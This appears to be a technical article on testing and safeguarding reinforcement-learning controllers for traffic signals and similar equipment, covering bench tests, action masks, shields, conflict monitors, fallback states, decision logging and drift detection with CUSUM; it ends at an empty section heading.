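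Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, connected a real signal computer to a junction simulated on a laptop. The computer, an Econolite model built in 2021, sat in a laboratory cabinet without lamps. A program linking it to the simulation checks each requested pair of phases for conflicts, sends the request on, and then drops all further commands until the signal computer reports that the change is complete. With three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in all directions, each change took about 5.2 seconds. A controller that sends a request every second would therefore lose five requests at each change, which an ordinary simulator would not show.

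The program stops sending commands if a change takes longer than 10 seconds, if five messages in a row get no answer, or if the simulation keeps falling behind real time. It resumes only when a recovery function resets it. This is reasonable in a bench test, but on a street something else would have to control the lights until the reset.

Zhang and colleagues report an average delay below one millisecond, but this covers only the time from the controller's decision to the moment the message leaves the laptop. In the one command they trace in detail, the signal computer took another 7.5 milliseconds to reply, followed by the five seconds of yellow and red. They say their figure does not guarantee the delay for the whole chain.

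The conflict grid in the printed design needs correcting before anyone copies it. The conflict check looks up each pair of phases in this grid, where a 1 is supposed to mean a conflict. The printed grid instead has a 1 for all eight permitted pairs, including the four used in the experiment, and a 0 for forbidden pairs such as left turns from two crossing streets. The experiment ran, so the code presumably has it right. A completely reversed grid would fail at the first command, but a single wrong entry could go unnoticed for months, so a tester should deliberately request every forbidden pair. There are only eight when each pair takes one phase from each of two rings.

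The team also calls its testbed the first for this kind of control, which is doubtful. *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), a report for the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT), describes a similar test of max-pressure control, a rule that sets the signals from vehicle counts upstream and downstream. It concludes that this rule can run safely on North American signal hardware. That is a fair conclusion about the hardware, but the drivers in the test were simulated.

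Hardware tests run in real time, so training the Lemgo controller on a bench would have taken 97 days. Ten of its simulated rush hours could be run within half a day, which is enough to find a command that the cabinet always rejects. For pumps and power equipment, *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) separates controller tests, which exchange only low-voltage signals, from power tests. A controller test can show that a command to close a valve arrives on time, but not the pressure surge that closing it would cause, because there is no water in the pipe.

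LibSignal++ is a small physical test environment for traffic signal control. In *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control*, Zhang, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a road layout 14 feet (4.3 metres) square, with small robot cars, cameras and real signal controllers. An indoor positioning system records each car's actual position, so the team can check the camera's count. The team can also deliberately corrupt the sensor readings. According to Duckietown's *Reproducible Sim-to-Real Traffic Signal Control Environment*, the team ran three handwritten control rules repeatedly and found acceptably small variation between runs. Tests of learned controllers were still planned, so the results so far show that the measurements are repeatable but provide no evidence about learned controllers. The robot cars also don't reproduce the impatience of human drivers.

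Shadow mode tests a controller with data from the real site, without the risk of letting it act. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, places shadow mode third in a planned release sequence, after simulation and a small physical test plant and before gradual introduction. The learned speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 in Tennessee also went through a shadow test.

A log of commands that nobody carried out can mislead engineers. Suppose the learned controller requests green for the west, but the existing controller keeps the north green for another 30 seconds. The log then contains 30 requests for the west, one per second, and the learned controller appears to be stuck. Had the first request taken effect, the western queue might have cleared and the other 29 requests would never have occurred. Engineers can count and investigate the disagreements in such a log,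 but they cannot use it to calculate the delay the learned controller would have caused.

Comparing a controller's commands with those of the old rules is still worthwhile. Luo and colleagues did this and found that their own limits had mistakenly forbidden several good commands.

A limited release then shows how people and equipment respond. Alternating controllers by day, as in the DeepMind and Trane trials, works well because both run in similar weather and any carry-over from one to the other lasts hours at most. Many faults found at this stage have little to do with learning. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building where failures often came from communication errors rather than the control methods.

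A small release can also make a controller look better than it is. A controller may shorten the queues at one junction by moving them to the next, so the measurements should include neighbouring junctions. The title of *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) suggests a similar problem in buildings.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller passes every trial. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

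$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

A hundred nights without a dark street therefore put the failure rate below 3% a night, which still allows 11 such failures a year. To show that they happen less than once a year, a town needs three years (1,095 nights) without one. Systems that send frequent commands need even more trials without a failure. Zhang and colleagues timed 216 commands on their bench. Even if all of them had worked, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.4% per command, which allows 120 failures a day at one command every 10 seconds.

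The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials are independent. The 288 decisions on one hot day share the same weather and sensors, so for many faults they count as little more than one trial. Ten streets tested on the same night count as ten trials only for faults that occur separately on each street, since a storm or a software error would affect all of them. Repeating a simulation with the same random seed does not add an independent trial.

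Simulated trials give evidence only about failures that the simulator can produce. Three thousand runs without such a failure put its rate below 0.1% in the simulator, but that limit holds on the street only to the extent that the simulator models the causes correctly. The runs put no limit on the rate of other failures. SUMO's default drivers do not crash, so a million simulated rush hours without a crash mostly reflect the driver model. Al Rafi and colleagues left pedestrians out of their benchmark, so no number of runs in it could put an upper limit on the risk to someone on a crossing.

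The count also applies to only one version of the controller. Strictly, when engineers retrain a controller every day, as in the DeepMind and Trane trials, the count restarts from zero each day. Retraining doesn't change a fixed rule that checks every command, so the rule's clean record can keep growing.

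## Limits and fallbacks while the controller runs

Fixed rules can act at several points between a learned controller and the equipment it runs. Some remove forbidden commands before the controller chooses, and others correct its choice afterwards. In American traffic signal cabinets, a separate device checks the voltage on the wires to the lamps, regardless of the controller's commands.

| Layer | What it reads | Decision rule | How it fails |
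|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Current phase, elapsed times, list of allowed changes | Give forbidden commands zero probability | Its rules differ from the cabinet's, or it forbids everything |
| Shield | The same, plus a model of what could happen next | Block any command that could make a breach unavoidable | The model leaves out something that happens on the street |
| Safety guard | The chosen command and a few measurements | Replace the command if a condition holds | The threshold is wrong, or two guards demand opposite things |
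| Simplex switch | The measured state of the plant | Hand over to a trusted controller while it can still recover | It switches too late, or both controllers rely on one broken sensor |
| Conflict monitor | Voltages at the lamp terminals | Force flashing if a forbidden combination lasts too long | Its list of permitted combinations is wrong, or someone has switched a check off |

### Removing or replacing single commands

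A network that picks phases first gives each phase $a$ a score $z_a$, then turns the scores into probabilities. Peng, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System*, use the standard form of action masking, which is equivalent to

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{z_b}}$$

where $m_a$ is 1 for a permitted phase and 0 for a forbidden one. If three phases score 2, 1 and 0, the network picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Masking the first leaves the other two with 73% and 27%, and the forbidden phase has no chance at all.

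If the mask forbids every action, the formula divides zero by zero and the controller has no command to send. Contradictory rules caused a similar deadlock in the DeepMind and Trane cooling trials. At a junction, the usual solution is to always permit the current phase, but then another rule must ensure that the phase eventually ends.

A simple mask checks only the next command, while shielding also checks what that command could lead to. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) start from a precise statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the surroundings may behave. A program works out in advance which situations leave a safe way forward whatever happens next. The shield then blocks any command that could lead out of those situations. It can do this before the controller chooses, like a mask, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe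 choice.

Suppose a city promises that nobody waits more than 90 seconds to cross. At one junction, two crossings cannot have a walk signal at the same time. Each walk signal lasts 20 seconds, every change of phase takes 5 seconds, and people press both buttons at the same moment. A rule applied to each button separately would end the traffic's green at 85 seconds, so the first group would start walking at 90 seconds but the second would wait until 115. A shield that accounts for both crossings would end the green at 60 seconds, so the groups would start at 65 and 90.

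This protection depends on the model being accurate. If a technician lengthens the change of phase from 5 to 7 seconds and nobody updates the shield, the second group starts at 94 seconds. The model also has to stay small. Two waiting times between 0 and 90 seconds make only 8,281 combinations, but adding ten queues of up to 20 cars each would multiply that number by about 17 trillion. Engineers therefore have to leave out most of the traffic and hope that none of it affects the rule.

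A safety guard is simpler. It is an "if" statement that overrides a command, and an engineer can read it in a minute and test it in an afternoon. The minimum-crossing-time rule at Lemgo is one example. The learned speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 uses both masks and guards.

Guards get harder to manage as their number grows. Suppose one guard ends any green after 60 seconds, while another protects pedestrians until they have crossed. If someone is still on the crossing at 60 seconds, the two guards conflict, so the program must rank them and put the pedestrian first. Dozens of guards can conflict in ways that their writers did not anticipate.

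### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex arrangement replaces the whole controller instead of correcting single commands. The learned controller runs the plant as long as measurements stay within a chosen region. If they leave that region, a switch transfers control to a simpler, trusted controller. The boundary is hard to set because the trusted controller needs time to act.

Take a storm-water tank with a surface of 500 square metres and an inflow of 2 cubic metres per second. The trusted controller protects it by opening an outlet gate, which takes 120 seconds. If no water leaves until the gate is fully open, the level rises by

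$$\Delta h = \frac{Q\,t}{A} = \frac{2 \times 120}{500} = 0.48 \text{ metres}$$

where $Q$ is the inflow, $t$ the opening time and $A$ the surface area. The switch must therefore happen at least 0.48 metres below the brim. Even that is enough only if the open gate can release 2 cubic metres per second, since otherwise the level keeps rising.

A real tank needs a larger margin. If the switch reads the level every 30 seconds, the water can rise another 0.12 metres before the switch reacts. A level sensor that may read 5 centimetres too low brings the total to 0.65 metres. If the storm could also strengthen to 3 cubic metres per second, the margin becomes

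$$\frac{3 \times (120 + 30)}{500} + 0.05 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

In a tank three metres deep, the safety margin would keep the learned controller from using almost a third of the storage. A good controller would save that top third for the peak of the storm, so the margin removes capacity when it is most needed. A gate that opens in 60 seconds would cut the margin to 0.59 metres, and may be a better purchase than a more capable controller.

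The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If the learned controller took over again as soon as the tank fell below the switching level, it might close the gate, refill the tank and trigger another switch, and the gate would then open and close repeatedly. Setting the return level well below the switching level prevents this. An operator may also want to approve the return.

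A learned controller that has crashed sends no commands, so the switch to the fallback needs a time limit as well as a threshold. For a signal controller that sends one request per second, a five-second limit allows for a few lost messages and delays the takeover very little. The fallback must start from whatever phase is showing and complete that phase's minimum green and yellow. If it started at the beginning of its timetable, it could cut a pedestrian's crossing time short.

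### The monitor in the signal cabinet

All the layers described so far are software, and a fault in the signal computer could disable several of them at once. American traffic signal cabinets therefore contain a separate device, the conflict monitor. According to the U.S. Access Board, a federal agency for accessible design, newer cabinets replace the conflict monitor with a malfunction management unit, which also exchanges data with the signal computer.

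The signal computer operates electronic relays called load switches, which send mains power to the lamps through terminals in the cabinet. NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), the US manufacturers' standard known as TS 2, specifies that the monitor senses the voltages at those terminals. The monitor therefore measures what the lamps are receiving, even when that differs from what the signal computer commanded.

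The monitor groups the lamps into channels, such as the red, yellow and green for northbound traffic. The malfunction management units in Econolite's *Traffic Cabinet Components and Accessories* (2021) handle up to 16 channels, which form 120 pairs. A technician sets which pairs may show a green, yellow or walk signal together. If voltage appears on a forbidden pair for too long, the monitor registers a conflict.

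A conflict counts as "too long" well before it has lasted a second. In Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, a manual for an older type of monitor, a conflict shorter than 200 milliseconds is not a fault and one longer than 450 milliseconds always is. The manual gives 350 milliseconds as typical. This tolerance keeps brief electrical overlaps from shutting a junction down. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about six metres in 450 milliseconds.

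Besides conflicting greens, the monitor detects other faults listed in NEMA's 2016 edition of *Traffic Controller Assemblies*, including missing reds, yellow and red clearance intervals that are too short, wrong voltages and lost contact with the signal computer. A missing red matters because drivers who see a dark signal may not realise that they should stop.

When the monitor detects a fault, it cuts the current to one of its relays. According to Eberle Design, the cabinet's wiring should then switch the signals from normal operation to flashing. The cabinet in the City of Mesa's *Specification for Traffic Signal Cabinet Assemblies* (2019) has eight load switches for normal operation, and a separate flasher and four transfer relays for flashing. Because the monitor's relay needs current to keep the signals in normal operation, the signals should also start flashing if the monitor loses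 power.

The monitor can detect a conflict without identifying its cause. A faulty program, a stuck load switch and two crossed wires can all put the same dangerous voltage on the same terminals. The monitor is therefore a good backstop for a learned controller, whose mistakes are hard to list in advance. It would also catch a conflict caused by a wrong entry in a software conflict grid like the one in the bench test by Zhang and colleagues, unless someone had programmed the monitor from the same faulty grid.

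TS 2 gives up a little of this independence for more checks. The monitor and the signal computer regularly exchange information and check each other, so the monitor can also react when the computer stops responding. But a failed data link can set a junction flashing even though its lamps are working correctly. A town that adds a learned controller should test whether the extra messages slow the signal computer's responses to the monitor.

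The monitor can fail without warning. If its list wrongly permits a pair, the error has no effect until that pair turns green. One check can also be turned off unintentionally. Eberle Design says that its monitor stops looking for missing reds when an input called Red Enable is inactive. The company recommends testing the unit at least once a year. WSDOT, the Washington State transport department, has a test procedure for the monitor supplied with each cabinet.

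### What flashing costs

The Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual* says that all approaches should flash red after a monitor fault. Drivers then treat the junction as a four-way stop. In the other common pattern, the main road flashes yellow and only the side street has to stop, which causes less delay. But the manual warns that mixing the two types can confuse drivers used to all-red flashing. A driver on the side street might pull out in front of a car, assuming that the main road has to stop too.

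The delay can be large. Suppose 2,400 cars an hour arrive at a junction that can serve 3,000 with working signals but only 1,500 as a four-way stop. After 30 minutes of flashing signals, 450 cars are waiting. Once the signals return to normal, the queue shrinks by 600 cars an hour and takes another 45 minutes to clear. The total delay is about 280 vehicle-hours, or between five and six minutes for each of the 3,000 cars that arrive during those 75 minutes. Some drivers would take another route, which would reduce the delay at the junction but shift some of it to other roads. At three in the morning, when there are few cars, the same fault might delay each driver by five seconds.

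Flashing also leaves pedestrians without a walk signal, so they have to judge whether each driver will stop. On a road with several lanes, a stopped vehicle can hide a pedestrian from a driver still moving in another lane.

These drawbacks make flashing a poor response to an ordinary software failure. If the learned controller crashes but the signal computer and wiring are sound, the signal computer can go back to its actuated program. If the detectors are also unreliable, it can run a fixed timetable. Flashing is for faults that make the signals themselves untrustworthy. Low voltage is an exception. NEMA requires the monitor to sense it before any other unit in the cabinet does and to put the junction into flash in an orderly way. The sequence reverses when power returns.

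### Legal commands in a harmful order

A conflict monitor could find no fault during an hour in which a pedestrian never gets to cross. The main road's green would be legal in every second of that hour, so the fault would lie in the sequence, and NEMA's list of monitoring functions includes no limit on waiting. The controller's score may not reflect the wait either, because Alsaqabi rewards his controller for cars that get through and penalises it for queues and waiting vehicles, with no term for pedestrians.

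A maximum-wait rule adds a clock for each movement. The clock starts when a car or pedestrian arrives, and a guard or shield forces the right phase before the limit expires. The limit has to be possible, however. Suppose a junction has four phases, each with a minimum green of 15 seconds and 5 seconds of yellow and red afterwards. A driver who arrives just as the green ends must wait at least

$$5 + 3 \times (15 + 5) = 65 \text{ seconds}$$

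The controller therefore cannot keep a 60-second limit if all four phases are in demand. With a 75-second limit, it can share only 10 seconds of extra green among the other three phases. With a 180-second limit, it can share 115 seconds, but some people then wait three minutes.

The clock also depends on detection to start. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* explains that actuated control skips pedestrians and vehicles it has not detected. If a push-button is broken, the clock never starts, and someone can wait indefinitely despite the 90-second limit. Giving every crossing a walk signal in each cycle avoids this, but it wastes green time when nobody is there.

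Alsaqabi's fixed phase order would give every movement another green within a few minutes, including those that his reward leaves out. But his 15-second minimum green may be too short for pedestrians. The larger road at his junction has four lanes in each direction. If each lane is 3.5 metres wide, a person walking at 1.2 metres per second needs about 23 seconds to cross all eight, and would still be in the road after the minimum green and 3 seconds of yellow. He designed these limits for simulated cars, so a town would have to recalculate them before it let pedestrians cross with that green.

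A harmful sequence can also block the next junction. Suppose two signals are 150 metres apart, with room for 20 queued cars per lane between them, and the second signal is red. The first lets one car per lane through every two seconds and may take 20 seconds to end its green. Ten more cars per lane can enter in that time, so the first signal has to begin changing when the road holds ten cars per lane, moving or stopped. A detector that covers only the last 45 metres before the second stop line can register about six queued cars per lane, so it could not trigger this rule in time. The guard also needs counts from the entrance to the road.

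Peng and colleagues limit queue length in the planning layer of a simulated corridor. The number of cars in the longest queue, multiplied by the space each stopped car takes up, must never exceed the length of the road. The resulting plan gives each junction a time window in which its learned controller may choose only certain phases, and a mask blocks the others. The plan depends on estimated flows and on the share of drivers who turn off, so a wrong estimate can still let queues fill the road.

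### Whether tight limits leave anything to learn

Critics of tight limits argue that a learned controller improves on a handwritten program by doing things the program would not do. If engineers fix the phase order, the minimum and maximum greens and the longest wait, the controller may have little left to decide. At the junction with a 75-second limit, for example, ten spare seconds per cycle can hardly justify the cost of cameras and a neural network.

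Alsaqabi's results count against the general claim. Even with its phase order and green limits fixed, his simulated controller cut delay by 46% compared with fixed-time control. It also beat an actuated controller with the same limits. However, he didn't test a controller without the limits, so his results cannot show how much they reduced the improvement.

Peng and colleagues come closer to measuring that loss of performance by comparing an unconstrained controller with two constrained ones. The unconstrained version improved travel time across the network at moderate demand but did less well in heavy traffic, where the version that had to follow a plan for maximum flow got the most vehicles through. The third, which had to keep a "green wave" of consecutive green lights along the main road, reduced stops there but sometimes made the network as a whole less efficient. The constraints were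 for coordination rather than safety, and all the traffic was simulated.

These results suggest that a limit can help when it carries information the controller lacks, such as how full the next road is. A limit that adds only caution reduces performance, and a town can estimate the loss by training the controller with and without the limit in the same simulator. If the limits that safety requires remove nearly all of the gain, the town should keep its actuated signals and save the money rather than shorten crossing times to make the learned controller look better.

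### Choosing a safe state

When no controller can be trusted, the equipment has to fall back to what engineers call a safe state, which differs between sectors.

| Equipment | Reasonable safe state | Harm if it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | All approaches flash red | Long queues and no walk signals |
| Variable speed-limit signs | Blank, so that the fixed signs apply | No early warning of queues |
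| Street lights | On | Wasted energy and light in bedrooms |
| Drinking-water pumps | A float switch keeps the tank between two levels | Higher electricity bills, no response to unusual demand |
| Storm-tank gate | Open, if the channel below can take the water | Flooding downstream if it can't |
| Data-centre cooling | Full cooling | High energy use and more wear |

Local conditions can reverse these choices. Opening a storm gate protects the tank but may flood an underpass below it, so the safe state could depend on the river level. A drinking-water pump left on eventually overfills the tank, and one left off eventually empties it, so the pump needs a very simple controller of its own.

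The safe state also has to be reachable after the failure that makes it necessary. A storm gate with an electric motor stays where it is when the power fails, so if its safe state is open, it needs a backup battery, a hand crank or a weight that pulls it open. Street lights are easier, because a relay can turn them on by itself when the control signal disappears, as long as they still have power.

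### How fallbacks fail

A shared sensor can disable the main controller and its fallback together. Suppose the level sensor in the storm tank fails in one storm out of 100. If the Simplex switch has a second sensor that fails just as often but independently, both sensors fail in one storm out of 10,000. If the switch uses the same sensor as the learned controller, both lose their reading in one storm out of 100, however carefully engineers chose the 0.95-metre margin. Two identical sensors in the same dirty water are not fully independent, so a pressure sensor and a mechanical float make a better pair.

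At a junction, an actuated fallback normally uses the same detectors as the learned controller, so a dead detector can leave an approach on red under both. TS 2 detectors for induction loops help by reporting broken loops, short circuits and other faults separately for each channel, so the signal computer can treat the affected lane as permanently occupied. A camera in heavy rain may give a plausible reading of an empty road and no fault message. A fixed timetable is a safer fallback in that case because it needs no detectors.

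Fixed timetables go out of date, and Alsaqabi notes that they often come from old traffic surveys. Suppose a stored fallback plan gives a side street 20 seconds of green in every 90-second cycle, enough for ten cars a cycle, or 400 an hour. If a new housing estate has raised demand to 500 since the last survey, the queue grows by 100 cars for every hour the fallback runs. Nobody would notice the problem beforehand, because the learned controller has been giving the street more green. The US Federal Highway Administration's 2009 manual on traffic control devices advises engineers to review the timing of signals already in operation. With a learned controller in charge, that review should include the fallback plan. Running the fallback for an hour at a quiet time each month would show that it still starts, but only a peak-hour test or a simulation would show whether its timings are adequate.

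Staff can also lose the ability to control equipment by hand. The lights at Minnechaug Regional High School in Wilbraham, Massachusetts, stayed on from August 2021 to February 2023 because nobody could switch them off. A conventional networked system installed in 2012, not a learned controller, ran the lights. Malware corrupted its server, which then went into its default mode, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Mitigating Risks from Smart Technology in School Buildings* (2023).

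Leaving the lights on by default was sensible for a short emergency. Kennedy (2023) writes in *Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000* that the superintendent told reporters the system was designed to do this if anything went wrong, particularly in a fire. But the school had no override switch, no administrative access to the server and no backup software. Cristantiello (2023) reports in *This Mass. high school's lights have been stuck on* that district officials wrote that they had no manageable way to override the default without shutting down other essential systems.

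According to NBC10 Boston's *The Lights Have Been On At a Massachusetts School*, about 7,000 lights were affected, and teachers removed bulbs from classroom fixtures by hand. The company that installed the system had changed owners several times, and the district needed weeks to find someone at the company who knew the system. The district ordered parts in November 2021. The main server arrived in March 2022, but supply problems delayed the rest of the hardware until October 2022 and the software until February 2023.

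The Inspector General puts the cost of extra electricity and repairs at up to $150,000. Kennedy reports the district's estimates of $36,000 to $90,000 for electricity and about $60,000 for the repair, or $96,000 to $150,000 in total. District officials also said the system had saved about $2,000 a month over its first ten years, or about $240,000. The failure therefore cost roughly 40 to 60% of those savings.

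The replacement has a manual override. The Inspector General recommends that schools plan for software failure, with administrative access to the server, a manual override where possible, and staff who can run the system without the vendor. Before a city accepts a learned controller, it can test whether it is prepared for a failure by asking the night-shift operator to take the controller out of service and run the equipment by hand, with the network cable unplugged and without calling the vendor.

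## Monitoring, operator override and updates

An operator can take a controller out of service only after noticing that something is wrong. If a controller makes traffic on one side street wait a little longer each month, nobody passing by will notice. A city therefore needs automatic checks that flag suspicious behaviour, and records detailed enough to explain it.

### What to record

American traffic signal computers already log signal colours and detector events up to ten times a second, and staff use these logs to find faults before the public reports them, according to the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026). The standard list of event codes grew from 45 in 2008 to 117 by 2019, and the additions include detector faults. State transport departments differ widely in how much they use such data, which the National Academies attribute to funding, equipment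 and staffing.

Most of the events listed in FHWA's *A Methodology and Case Study* are changes, such as a light turning yellow or a detector switching off. An engineer can learn from such a log that the north approach got its green at 17:42, but not why a neural network sent the request. Nobody can read the reason from the network's weights either. The practical substitute is to save enough information to rerun the decision.

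| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, as the network received them | North queue 6, west queue 0 | Engineers can't tell a bad sensor from a bad decision |
| Command chosen | North green | A guard's decision looks like the network's |
| Command carried out | Hold the pedestrian phase | A refused command looks as if it took effect |
| Guard that acted | Minimum crossing time | Nobody knows which rule to examine |
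| Software version | Network 14, guard settings 6 | Engineers may rerun the decision on the wrong network |

The log needs to contain the readings as the network receives them, because software may rescale or repair a camera's counts first. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, running the saved version on the saved readings should reproduce the saved command. A mismatch means the log is incomplete or a different version was running. If the controller picks phases at random according to their probabilities, the log also needs the random numbers it used.

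Decision logs are cheap to store. At one decision per second and 500 bytes per record, a junction produces 43 megabytes a day, or about 16 gigabytes a year.

### Four signals worth watching

**Detector health** is the easiest to check. If 120 cars an hour normally arrive at random in a lane, the chance of seeing none for five minutes is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so a five-minute gap almost certainly means a fault or a closed road. At night, with six cars an hour, the chance is 61%. The alarm limit therefore has to change with the time of day. *Implementation of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* notes that data from the signal computer can reveal both failed detectors and traffic beyond what the signals were designed for.

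**Prediction error** is the difference between what a model predicted and what the sensors then reported. Suppose 12 cars are waiting, a 20-second green light normally lets ten through, and two more arrive meanwhile. The model predicts that four cars will remain, but the camera reports nine, so the error is five. A wet road, a blocked exit or a miscounting camera could explain it. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) proposes monitoring such errors because learned controllers often fit their training environment too closely.

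Errors in predicting traffic can reveal changes even when every reading looks normal. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same readings at a junction can lead to very different traffic a few minutes later. For example, nine cars at 16:00 may once have been the end of a rush, but after a supermarket opens nearby they may be the start of one. The prediction model has to use the command that was carried out rather than the one the controller requested, since otherwise every refused request would look like a change in traffic.

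Guard interventions are worth counting as episodes, so that a request the guard blocks every second for 20 seconds counts once. If the count rises, traffic may have changed, a technician may have altered a minimum green time, or a new version may behave differently. A fall to zero is also worth a site visit, because the guard may have stopped working.

**Outcomes for each group of users** can show long waits that an average hides. If 200 people wait 30 seconds at a crossing during the day and five wait three minutes at night, the average wait is under 34 seconds. A town should therefore record the longest waits at each crossing and side street. The time from a button press to the walk signal is a better measure than the controller's count of waiting pedestrians, because that count drops when somebody gives up and crosses on red.

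### Finding a small change that lasts

A limit on single readings finds large, sudden changes but can miss a small one that persists. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest reading, $\mu$ its normal mean and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. Readings that stay high push $S$ up, and ordinary readings pull it back towards zero. An alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

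Suppose the reading is a junction's hourly average prediction error, measured in cars. It normally has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 4.

| Hour | Reading | Reading − 2 − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
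| 7 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 4.5, alarm |

A limit of three standard deviations above normal, or 5 cars, would never have triggered an alarm, because the highest reading is 3.9. The last zero also gives an estimate of when the change began, here hour 5.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends a slack of half the change one wants to detect and gives a formula for how often false alarms occur. With the settings above, false alarms occur about once every 340 readings, or once in two weeks, and the test takes about eight hours on average to detect a lasting rise of one car. Raising the threshold to 5.07 lengthens the time between false alarms to six weeks and adds only about two hours to the detection time.

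These figures assume independent readings, but successive queue lengths are correlated, since most of the cars in a queue now were there ten seconds ago. In an example from Bourazas, moderate correlation cuts the average gap between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and run the test on the prediction errors. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes this use of CUSUM for self-driving cars.

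### How detectors perform on learned controllers

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft, using nine kinds of fault with 20 flights each. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random moment during a fault as more suspicious than a random moment from the same part of a normal flight, so 0.5 is chance. The prediction-error detector averaged 0.874 and CUSUM averaged 0.495. CUSUM also had the lowest score of nine detectors in three comparisons in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

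CUSUM may still be useful at a junction. It only adds up evidence, so its results depend heavily on which quantity it monitors. The version above detects increases but not decreases. A town should test it on recorded faults from its own junctions before relying on it.

A detector can also score well and still raise the alarm late. After a fault began, the prediction-error detector took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, counting flights without an alarm as 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest error in a set of normal flights, which kept false alarms rare but made the detector slow. When they altered the physics for only one of the four commands, the detector scored 0.636 and gave no useful warning before the flight ended.

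*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler detector that uses two numbers per sensor, the recent average and a measure of how closely the latest reading resembles those before it. The paper reports accuracy about five percentage points above strong alternatives, with roughly 600 times less computing. That would suit a small roadside computer, although the tests used standard simulated tasks and did not include traffic.

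### Measuring drift in traffic

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, looked for drift only in traffic counts. They trained a controller on traffic from 7 to 8 on a Tuesday morning at a simulated junction in Orem, Utah, then ran it unchanged at other hours of the same day. The distance in the table measures how differently the cars were spread over the junction's eight movements.

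| Hour | Distance from training | Cars that got through | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 0 | 98% | 74 seconds |
| 9–10 | 0.032 | 89% | 221 seconds |
| 14–15 | 0.067 | 70% | 315 seconds |
| 17–18 | 0.069 | 66% | 635 seconds |

The large deterioration may partly reflect the total number of cars, which also differed between these hours, and no other controller was run for comparison. In further tests, 500 extra cars an hour lengthened trips by 76%, while a change in how traffic was distributed, measured as a distance of 0.02, lengthened them by 42%. A town that monitors only the distribution of traffic would miss the effect of volume.

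Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using a controller when the distance reaches 0.04, where trips take roughly twice as long. This rule would have switched off their own controller in both afternoon hours. It is probably better to train the controller on a whole day.

The definition also needs fixing before anyone uses that threshold. The paper describes the distance as the largest gap between running totals of the eight shares, but its formula for traffic takes the largest gap in any single share. If movements 1 to 4 each lose one percentage point and movements 5 to 8 each gain one, the running totals give 0.04 and the single shares give 0.01. The threshold requires switching the controller off at 0.04 but not at 0.01. Renumbering the movements can also change the running-total result, even when traffic stays the same.

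### The alarm burden

A traffic signal controller that makes a decision every 10 seconds makes 8,640 a day, so controllers at 100 junctions make 864,000. If a detector checks every decision and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of them, operators get about 86 false alarms a day. Checking these takes more than seven hours at five minutes each. If three real faults also occur that day and the detector finds them all, about one alarm in 30 is real.

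Existing detectors are far less accurate than that. When Mittag and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the moments during a fault, even their best detector flagged 38% of normal moments, averaged over the nine faults. At that rate, 100 junctions would produce about 327,000 false alarms a day.

People who receive mostly false alarms respond more slowly, and some eventually stop responding. Human-factors researchers call this alarm fatigue. Reminding operators to pay attention does little to prevent it, because ignoring an alarm is a reasonable habit when 29 out of 30 are false, even though it means missing the real one.

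A town can reduce false alarms by checking less often. With the hourly CUSUM test above, 100 junctions would produce about seven false alarms a day, or between two and three with the higher threshold. Software can also combine alarms that share a cause, such as a rainstorm that blurs 60 cameras. An alarm about a broken push-button at a busy crossing should go to an operator at once, while one about a slow rise in prediction error can wait for the maintenance team's morning list.

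### Faulty and falsified readings

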